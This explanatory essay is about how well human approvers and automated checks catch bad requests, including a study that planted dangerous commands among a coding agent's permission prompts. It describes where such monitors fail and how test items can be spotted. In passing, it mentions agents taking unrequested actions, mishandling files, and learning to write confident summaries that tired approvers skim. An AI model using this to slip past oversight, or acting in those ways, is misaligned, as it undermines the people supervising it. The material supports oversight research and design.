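About half of the judges had a median approval time of three minutes or less. Twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few approved half of their warrants within about a minute. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

Different workloads probably can't explain a gap that large, because judges in the same district take turns on call and should receive a broadly similar mix of requests over time. But the assignment isn't random. Police officers told the researchers they sometimes held a request until a more favorable judge came on duty.

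Approval times fell by about 13 seconds for each year a judge had served, other things being equal. Experienced judges may find the important facts sooner, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Former defense lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges, which surprised the researchers. Approval rates varied from nearly 100% for some judges to less than 80% for others.

The researchers take these differences and the denials as evidence that the system as a whole isn't pure rubber-stamping. That seems fair, but it doesn't help someone whose warrant went to a judge who spends one minute on a review. A company would probably learn more by comparing approvers who handle similar requests than by comparing them with an outside standard, since nobody knows how long a proper review should take.

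### The judges' replies

Judges and court officials have offered several innocent explanations for the short times, and the study can test some of them.

Some requests are simple enough to read quickly. A warrant to draw a suspected drunk driver's blood follows a standard form, and the evidence is disappearing while the judge reads. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune that judges can read these warrants in under 30 seconds, and that blood-draw warrants made up about a third of the nearly 300 approved that quickly in one year.

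Judge James Blanch pointed out that a judge who has already read and denied a request needs little time to check the corrected version when it is resubmitted.

Shaughnessy also said that officers often submit many affidavits for one crime scene, sometimes as many as 70, with only a sentence or two changed. The judge then skips to the new part. To test this, the researchers measured the overlap between every pair of approved affidavits with the Jaccard coefficient:

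*J*(*A*, *B*) = words that *A* and *B* share ÷ all words in *A* and *B*

A coefficient of 1 means that the two are identical. The researchers recalculated the review times without any affidavit that scored 0.9 or more against another. For each explanation, they could see how far the median moved:

| Approvals included | Median approval time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drunk-driving warrants | 3:11 |
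| First submissions only | 2:53 |
| Without near-identical affidavits | 2:38 |

None of these explanations accounts for the short median. The test for near-identical affidavits is the least precise, because it removes the first affidavit in a batch along with the copies, even though the judge should read the first in full. It also ignores whether the same judge saw both the first affidavit and the copy. But if copies explained the fastest approvals, they should be much more common among those approvals, and their share of approvals made within a minute was within four percentage points of their share of all approvals.

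Shaughnessy's point about phone calls is harder to answer because the timestamps don't show them. An officer may have called beforehand to discuss the case, so the judge already knew the facts when opening the document. Judges told the researchers that they occasionally talk to the officer first but that this is relatively rare, and there is no way to check. A company can do better by asking approvers to record any earlier conversation.

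Michael Drechsel, a court administrator, made the most fundamental objection, that review time is the wrong measure. He said what matters is whether judges approve warrants without probable cause, and that the courts hadn't seen them do so. That is the right question, but the researchers couldn't answer it from timestamps, because nobody knows how many of the 33,465 requests deserved approval. They read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very thin grounds. They also read 40 of those approved within a minute. One of these, approved in 39 seconds, authorized police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without naming an owner, so taken literally it covered anyone's phone of that description. These samples show that mistakes got through, but they are too small to show that fast reviews produced more of them.

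The fact that courts have not seen improper approvals is also weak evidence, because few people are in a position to report one. Blanch had received two challenges to warrants in six years. If the police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no trial at which a lawyer could object.

Steven Burton, who represents Utah's defense lawyers, replied that a judge who approves a good warrant without reading it is right only by coincidence. Such an approval is still a rubber stamp. Burton's group and the Libertas Institute, a think tank, wanted a law requiring judges to give written reasons.

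Blanch also estimated that a review usually takes five to ten minutes. The researchers report that judges were "genuinely shocked" to hear that any review took under a minute, and they suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on reviews. An approver's own estimate is therefore less reliable than a log.

### Who records the time

The judges in Utah didn't time their own reviews, and the Department of Public Safety had no obvious reason to make the reviews look longer. A company that sells or runs an approval system may well have one.

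The approver's device is the best source of information about what was on the screen. It can record when the page was in front of other windows and whether the approver scrolled to the end, which brings the upper limit on reading time closer to the actual time. But the approver controls the device and can change its clock, and malware can send false reports.

The operator's server can record when it sent the text and when it received the approval, and the approver can't alter either time. The gap between them shows the most time the approver could have spent reading, but only if the server holds back the text until the approver opens the request. If the notification email already contains the text, the approver may have read it before opening the request. The operator can also edit its own log afterwards.

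An independent timestamping service protects against that. The company sends the service a hash of a record, and the service signs the hash together with the current time:

timestamp = Sign(service's private key, *H*(record) ‖ time)

Anyone with the service's public key can then check that the record existed by that time. The service never sees the record, so the payment stays confidential. A company could send a hash of its log every few minutes. After that, it couldn't change a logged review time from 40 seconds to five minutes without detection.

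However, a timestamp shows when a record existed, not whether the event in it took place. A dishonest operator could log an "opening" at 14:00, have it timestamped, and show the manager the page only at 14:05. To prevent this, the manager can tap the security key twice, once to open the request and once to approve it. Each time, the signed data includes a fresh timestamp from the service, which shows that the tap came after that timestamp. The service then timestamps the signature, which shows that the tap came before this second timestamp. If the first tap falls between 14:00:00 and 14:00:02 and the second between 14:03:10 and 14:03:12, the review lasted between 3 minutes 8 seconds and 3 minutes 12 seconds. An extra tap seems acceptable for a $500,000 transfer but would be a nuisance for routine payments.

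The approval in Schrock's example already includes an interval of 3 minutes and 57 seconds between the payment system issuing a random number and accepting the signature. If the manager first saw the request after the system issued the number, they could have read at most about 940 words at the average speed. But if the system issues the number only when the manager is ready to sign, which makes sense if the number expires quickly, the interval doesn't show how long the manager had to read. The company then needs a separate record of when the manager opened the request.

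### Why a minimum waiting time spoils the measure

De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a timer for judges would make officers wait longer but might not make judges read any more. The same could happen at a company that responds to 40-second approvals in its log by disabling the "approve" button for the first two minutes.

A minimum review time would also destroy evidence that someone approved too quickly to have read the text, which is the only thing review time can establish. More than a quarter of Utah's approvals took under two minutes. With a two-minute minimum, those judges could open the affidavit, answer email and come back, and their times would look like those of colleagues who had spent the two minutes reading. The log would no longer reveal rushed approvals of any text short enough to read in two minutes. A delay of about a second to prevent accidental taps, like the one in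 Android's confirmation screen, doesn't cause this problem.

Targets have a similar effect even when the software doesn't enforce them. If managers know that the company questions every approval under two minutes, they can leave the page open a little longer, or open the next request before finishing the last. It seems better to record the times without setting a target, and to have a second person look at the fast approvals. Approvers should know that the company keeps these records, and the company should ask about a fast approval before reprimanding anyone, since the manager may already know the details from a phone call with Vendor X that morning.

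## Testing approvers with planted bad requests

A manager may spend a plausible time on every payment and still fail to stop a bad one. Companies often look to the approval rate, the share of all requests that an approver approves, and 97% sounds alarmingly high. But a careful approver and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 requests are bad:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Refuses 90% of bad and 2% of good | Refuses 3% at random |
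|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 9 | 0.3 |
| Good requests refused | about 20 | about 30 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Bad requests approved | 1 | about 10 |

Investigating the refusals would help a little, since about a third of the first approver's refusals are bad requests and almost none of the second's are. But it wouldn't show how many bad requests each one approved. To find the first approver's one mistake, an auditor might have to recheck hundreds of approved payments.

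An approval rate of 100% is informative. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its work. If an approver has approved all 1,000 requests and ten later turn out to be bad, the approver caught none of the ten.

To learn more, the company needs planted requests, which are deliberately bad requests placed among real ones and set up so that approving them has no effect. The catch rate is the share of planted requests that the approver refuses.

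### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, the automated check on its coding agent's actions, would become the default on several plans. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The researchers then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

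| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 15.7%), while auto mode caught 89%.

People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A company that used both and stopped whatever either one refused would have caught 943 commands, up from 937 with auto mode alone.

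Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many similar requests. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

Other people who work with agents describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Of 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically. Some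 users had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

When testers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, their approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general. About one in 112 approved commands would still be dangerous. At the 5% catch rate after 50 prompts, the figure would be about one in 102, close to the one in 100 that would result from refusing at random.

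### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in a test environment and had no work of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

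Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, the kind that auto mode is supposed to recognize. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows why that second number matters. Mahmud asked 12 AI models to review computer chip designs. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

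Each tester saw only one dangerous command. The result could therefore mean that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or that one person in seven nearly always notices and the rest almost never do. A company that wants to know how often a particular manager notices bad requests has to test that manager repeatedly.

In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does less damage, whether it comes from a person or from auto mode.

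### How rarity affects detection

People have done much better in some other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 scripted actions representing one day. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

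| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most helpful display | 50% | 75.8% |

The tests differ in many ways, including how bad the requests were. In Yan's study, 88% of people who approved every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed, while 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling. But the rarity of bad requests plausibly explains much of the gap. Someone who has just refused two requests is more likely to expect another bad one than someone who has seen 50 harmless commands.

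Psychologists have studied this effect in visual search, usually by asking people to look for a letter or a weapon in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that they saw one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in willingness, so the average may be too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly tells people that there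 was nothing to find. An approval system that showed a green tick after each harmless request might have the same effect.

If approvers work the same way, a company that plants many bad requests will make them seem common, and approvers will catch a larger share of them during the test than on an ordinary day.

That can also be a benefit if the planting never stops. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls. Ten percent of the ordinary pictures contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra pictures with a T into 250 ordinary ones, raising the overall share with a T to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, with few false alarms. Further experiments suggested that this happened because Ts seemed more common, not because of the feedback after each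 extra picture.

However, the benefit mainly applied to targets like the planted ones. If a company plants only wrong account numbers, its managers may get better at noticing those but not duplicate invoices. Of seven earlier remedies summarized in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

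### Threat images at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. A threat image projection system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that the threat was fictitious. Many countries require such systems. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

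*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% among screeners at one European airport. The screeners had training and regular feedback, and knew to expect test images. The result is encouraging for such a repetitive job, but a gun in a bag may be easier to recognize than a dangerous command.

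The 88% may also overstate how many real threats the screeners would find. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images where the system had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners might therefore learn to recognize test images by their flaws instead of learning to recognize threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners looking for rare items. That figure doesn't come from the same airport, but it is a reason not to assume that screeners catch real threats as often as test ones.

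Approvers could also recognize planted payment requests without reading them closely. The requests might all arrive on a Monday, use round amounts, lack the usual attachments or list unfamiliar suppliers. The person who prepares them should start from a real request, change only what is needed to make it bad, and then ask a colleague who knows the system to pick the planted ones out of a mixed pile. If the colleague can do this without reading the details, the approvers can too.

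### Planted faults can be easier than real ones

Even a planted request that looks authentic may contain a fault that is easier to catch than a real one. Mahmud compared real and artificial bugs in the same 42 chip designs. The real bugs were mistakes AI models made while trying to write a correct design. A program created the artificial ones by changing a single detail, such as an operator. In 504 reviews of each kind, 12 AI reviewers missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 artificial ones (1.8%).

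Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out as a single oddity, while a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The same is probably true of invoices. A fraudster works hard to make a request convincing, while an employee who has to prepare 30 planted requests quickly may just change a digit in each.

These reviewers were AI models, and good evidence on people is hard to find. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 programming students, who fixed deliberately inserted bugs at the next attempt more often than natural ones. But the students already knew the code had failed, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the bugs themselves. The result is at least consistent with inserted bugs being simpler.

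Missing information in a request may be especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. For the invoice agent, an omission could be a missing delivery note or a contract without its cancellation clause. People writing a test could easily leave out such faults, because a wrong number comes to mind first.

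The best source is probably the company's own history. It can replay bad requests that the agent really made, with the dates and names changed, alongside faults that somebody invented. Ghanem proposes a ratio for comparing them:

*ρ* = miss rate on the machine's own faults ÷ miss rate on independently planted faults

If *ρ* is 1, the invented faults are as hard to catch as the machine's own. Mahmud's results correspond to a *ρ* of about 3, which means an approver who misses 10% of the invented faults might miss 30% of the real ones. The company should not use this value in its own calculations, since payments and people may be quite different from chip designs and AI models.

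### How to run the test

The company first lists the faults it expects an approver to catch, such as a changed bank account, a duplicate invoice or a payment to a supplier outside the contract. It then prepares easy and difficult examples of each. Difficulty strongly affects how many faults people catch, as the Queensland banking study showed with altered account numbers, so a catch rate means little without a description of the faults.

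Before using a planted request, the company should give it to a competent colleague who has plenty of time and the same screen and documents as the approver. If the colleague can't find the fault, the request tests the quality of the information rather than the approver's attention. The result is still useful, but the company shouldn't blame the approver for missing the fault.

Keeping planted requests harmless takes more care with signed approvals than it did in Anthropic's experiment, because an approver who falls for one produces a valid signature on a bad payment. In Schrock's format, the payment system could mark the random number for a planted request as used before the approver sees the request. The system would then reject the approval no matter who submitted it. The company should also have a timestamping service sign a hash of the list of planted requests in advance, so that nobody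 can later pass off a real mistake as a test.

A correct refusal can also cause harm. A manager who spots a fraudulent account number may call the supplier or ask the bank to freeze a payment. As soon as the manager decides, someone should tell them that the request was a test.

Approvers should know that the company plants requests, but not when, how many or of what kind. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and replacing them regularly. The people who prepare the requests shouldn't be approvers, and two approvers who sit next to each other shouldn't get the same planted request on the same day. Some planted requests should come late in a long session, when Anthropic's testers did worst.

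In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest giving approvers who miss one a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. Approvers who fear for their jobs may start to refuse anything unusual. The company should therefore track how many good requests each approver refuses, and could mix in a few good requests that look odd.

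### How many to plant, and how to read the result

Suppose that a manager catches 30 planted requests out of 30. An approver with a miss rate of *q* would catch all *k* planted requests with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Planted requests, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
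|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

So after catching 30 out of 30 planted requests, the manager may still miss nearly one bad request in ten. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula for checks on AI drafts and gives the approximation that it takes about 3/*q* checks without a failure to show that the failure rate is below *q*.

If a manager misses three of 30 planted requests, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. It would be unwise to discipline a manager who caught 27 and reward one who caught 29.

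The manager with time for 24 reviews a day would need 30 working days to see 30 planted requests at one a day, and would spend two and a half hours in total reviewing them. But if one real request in 100 is bad, this raises the share of bad requests from 1% to about 5%, which may make the manager more alert. Planting one request in every 100 would disturb the work much less, but the test would take about six months. A slow, permanent test seems better than a short burst before an audit, because any extra alertness it creates becomes part of the ordinary job.

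The formula assumes that the planted requests are equally hard to catch and that the approver's attention stays the same. Neither is quite true, so the company should also look at the results by type of fault and by time of day. Pooling several people's results can hide a serious problem. If ten approvers each see three planted requests and together catch 27, they may all be fairly good, or nine may catch everything while the tenth catches nothing.

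A refusal doesn't prove that the approver found the fault. In Mahmud's study, the model Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

### Should people still approve routine actions?

Anthropic responded to its results by giving the routine decisions to auto mode. Its other evidence also supports this choice, though less clearly. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. In deliberate attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the mode.

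Mitchell and colleagues would put more effort into helping the overseer. They argue that supervising a machine that is usually right wears away the attention and skill the job requires, so people are least prepared when the machine fails. Their remedies include having approvers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, scheduling breaks, having people occasionally do the underlying work without AI, and dropping productivity targets that reward fast approval. They also worry about training agents on approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

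Hossain and colleagues' position paper has no new experiment, but it contains some evidence that better prompts help approvers catch bad requests. In one of its examples, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an outside auditor, and the agent asks to send that auditor a file. The request looks fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows that the user had said not to share. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the bad requests. When they also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a display that stated the consequence in one sentence and linked it to the evidence, they approved 24.2%.

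Most of that improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organizing them better could be due to chance. People took a median of 33 seconds with the best display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and they approved slightly fewer good requests (85.8% compared with 91.7%). They still approved about a quarter of the bad requests, in a test where half of all requests were bad. The researchers also tried using the software behind the display to block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 43.3% to 5.0%.

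The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgment, and Anthropic still leaves high-stakes changes to human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes, and calls for human decisions at set points, depending on the risk and on whether someone can undo the action.

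People who are shown only the suspicious cases don't necessarily decide them well. In one version of Yan's study, an automated check handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People approved 142 of the 308 prompts about those seven, or 46%. Those who were asked about every action approved 40%, so reducing the number of prompts brought no visible improvement. This may be partly because the prompts described each action without saying why the check had picked it out.

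The case for an automated check seems strong for routine commands with recognizable dangers. It is much weaker for rare decisions that depend on facts the software doesn't have, such as whether a supplier is in financial trouble. Anthropic compared auto mode with people clicking through prompts as they typically do, not with rested, trained approvers who see a few requests a day with the documents beside them. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, checking a sample of actions afterwards would catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, but presents this as a hypothesis to be tested. A company can run both comparisons itself by sending the same planted requests to its approvers and its software.

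### Catching errors and answering for the decision

A manager with a poor catch rate may still need to sign. The signature may be meant to record who had the authority to spend the money and who will answer for it, and software doesn't gain that authority or accountability by being better at spotting wrong account numbers.

Ghanem distinguishes three things the system needs: someone to decide what it should do, someone to answer for the results, and someone able to stop it. Ghanem argues that all three roles belong to people under present rules, but that none requires a person to approve individual actions. The finance director could set the rules for payments, accept responsibility for the agent and keep the power to switch it off, while software checks each invoice.

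Giving approvers authority is also a problem if they have no means of checking what they approve. If the company makes the manager sign 400 payments a day, it can blame the manager for a fraudulent one, but the payments have not had a second check. Ghanem says that an approver who lacks the necessary skill, information or time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

A company that uses the manager's signature only to authorize a request, not to show that the manager checked it, should say so in the approval record and name the person or software that checked the account number. An auditor can then ask what share of planted bad requests that person or software caught.

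## Asking approvers for reasons or answers

A manager who refuses every planted request for six months is probably a careful approver, but may still have approved the $500,000 transfer to Vendor X without understanding it. The signature doesn't show whether the manager understood that payment, so the evidence has to come from something else the manager does when approving it.

### Why no signature can certify understanding

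The manager would tap the same security key at the same moment to approve the request, whether they had read the contract and could explain why Vendor X changed its bank or had read nothing.

1. The authenticator receives a hash, detects a touch and perhaps checks a PIN or a fingerprint. None of this depends on what the manager understood.
2. The key can therefore produce the same signed bits in both versions. (Some signature methods mix in a random number, so the bits vary, but not with the manager's understanding.)
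3. A verifier who has only those bits runs a calculation on them, and the same bits give the same result.
4. If the result certifies understanding when the manager has read the contract, it also certifies understanding when the manager has read nothing.

A longer key or a safer chip would make it harder for someone else to produce the bits, but wouldn't affect any of these steps. In the terms of Bayes' rule:

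odds that the approver understood, given the record = odds beforehand × P(record | understood) / P(record | did not understand)

For a bare signature the ratio is about 1, so the record doesn't change the odds. The ratio may be slightly below 1, because people who understand requests sometimes refuse them, while someone who approves everything never does. To get a ratio well above 1, the company has to set a task that an approver who understood the request would usually complete and one who didn't would usually fail. The approver can then sign the result together with the request.

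### Gaze, keystrokes and video

A company could record more than a signature by filming approvers, tracking their eyes and logging their keystrokes. If people who examine a request tend to behave differently from people who don't, these recordings are some evidence of whether an approver examined it. They aren't conclusive, because the argument about signatures applies to them too. Both versions of the manager could leave the same recording, since people can stare at a contract while thinking about something else.

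In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested which signals differ. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in which a coding agent wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a "silent defect", a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one.

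| Signal | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The gaze result did not hold up. Among the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the difference in fixations was reversed.

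Time and typing pauses look more useful, but part of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect after finding it. An approver who only has to tap "refuse" wouldn't show the same pattern. And if a company told its managers that long pauses count as evidence of thought, they could stop typing for a while. Video is more useful for showing whether the manager or an assistant tapped the key, but for most payments that seems too small a benefit to justify filming people at work.

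### Asking approvers how sure they are

The easiest task is ticking a box labeled "I have read and understood this request." Approvers then have to judge their own understanding, and the evidence suggests that they aren't good at it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Participants who fixed the defect were barely more confident. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, but their confidence was no more accurate in the next three.

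Other studies have found similar results. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an agent's work. People using the display found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

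It may be better to ask approvers how thoroughly they checked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their own thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people rate themselves highly every time. The ratings would also stop being useful once a low one led to an uncomfortable conversation with the approver's manager.

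### The Utah proposal

Giving written reasons requires more of an approver than giving a rating. In 2019, the Libertas Institute and Utah's defense lawyers wanted a law that would have required judges approving a search warrant to highlight, copy and paste, or write down the part of the request that established probable cause. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Brian King, a state representative, would sponsor it.

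Highlighting a passage is the quickest of these methods, and it gives a defense lawyer something specific to dispute. But software can easily do the highlighting, and a judge who knows where the facts usually appear can do it without reading the form. A written reason takes longer and reveals more, at least if the judge actually wrote it.

In one case from the Tribune's report, an officer had stopped three cars leaving the same house over three days, and all the drivers had methamphetamine or heroin on them. The officer described the investigation in six pages, and a judge approved the search of the house in 27 seconds. The judge could probably have found and highlighted the three stops in that time. The highlight would show that the judge had seen a good reason to approve the search, but not that the judge had looked for anything wrong with the other five or so pages.

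The courts resisted the idea, and Judge Todd Shaughnessy called it "a solution in search of a problem". His objection concerns whether Utah needed reasons and leaves open whether they would work. It is also somewhat circular, because a record of reasons is one of the few ways to detect the problem.

Courts already enforce a duty to give reasons in other settings. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, describes a 1980 case in which the New Jersey Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge hadn't explained how he had estimated the sum he awarded.

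### Do written reasons improve decisions?

The clearest numbers come from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a study in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, which an AI model then reviewed. Each student received eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed, for example because they cited invented research. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to do the same and briefly justify every decision.

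| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

The students who had to give reasons accepted sound suggestions at least as often, so they hadn't just become more negative. Half of all the suggestions were flawed, and the proportion of accepted suggestions that were flawed fell from about 45% to 32%.

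The step added little time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to 297, or about 22 seconds more per decision. At that rate, a manager who reviews 24 payments a day would spend about nine more minutes on them, though a proper reason for a $500,000 transfer should take longer.

The reasons were much weaker as a record of understanding. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague praise such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some students repeated the AI's account of the benefits, and some pasted "Not really necessary" next to every flawed suggestion. The students who pasted that phrase made the right decision each time, but an auditor couldn't tell from it whether they had noticed anything wrong. Requiring approvers to write reasons can therefore improve their decisions even when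 the reasons are poor evidence of understanding.

The improvement may come from slowing down rather than from writing. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran three experiments with Chinese judges, some of whom saw information designed to make them dislike a defendant. The information had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. A forced pause had a similar effect. When judges delegated the writing, as they might to a law clerk, their bias became stronger.

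The judges in Liu's study were dealing with unfair feelings rather than wrong account numbers, so the results may not fully apply to invoice approval. But they are a warning against letting the invoice agent draft the manager's reasons. The manager would then be approving both the payment and the explanation, and might not examine either.

### Reasons that leave out the real influence

A person may give a fluent, specific reason that is not why they decided as they did. *Justice Is Less Blind and Less Legalistic than We Thought* describes an experiment in which 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied the defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant, and an earlier court decision, which was relevant. The earlier decision had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the judgment differed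 by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the earlier decision and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

The judges may have been sincere, as people often don't know what influenced them. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision. An experienced manager presumably has as many ways to justify a payment.

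People also leave influences they aren't supposed to have out of their stated reasons. Chinese courts don't allow judges to cite earlier cases as the basis for a judgment, and most judges have said in surveys that such cases play at most a marginal role. But in an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and usually opened the cases first. The cases seemed to influence their decisions significantly, yet the judges rarely mentioned them. The record of what they read was useful because the researchers could compare it with the judges' stated reasons. A company could likewise compare a manager's reasons with a log of the documents the manager opened, and should ask for an explanation if the manager cites a contract that the log shows nobody opened.

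Evidence that people leave out AI advice in the same way is less direct. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice with reasons shifted people's moral judgments about as much as the opinion of a human majority did. It also cites earlier work in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an AI agent tried to persuade people in scenarios such as donating to charity. When they explained their decisions, they mostly gave practical or personal reasons and mentioned the AI less often. Some of those reasons were surely real, so this doesn't prove that anyone hid the AI's influence.

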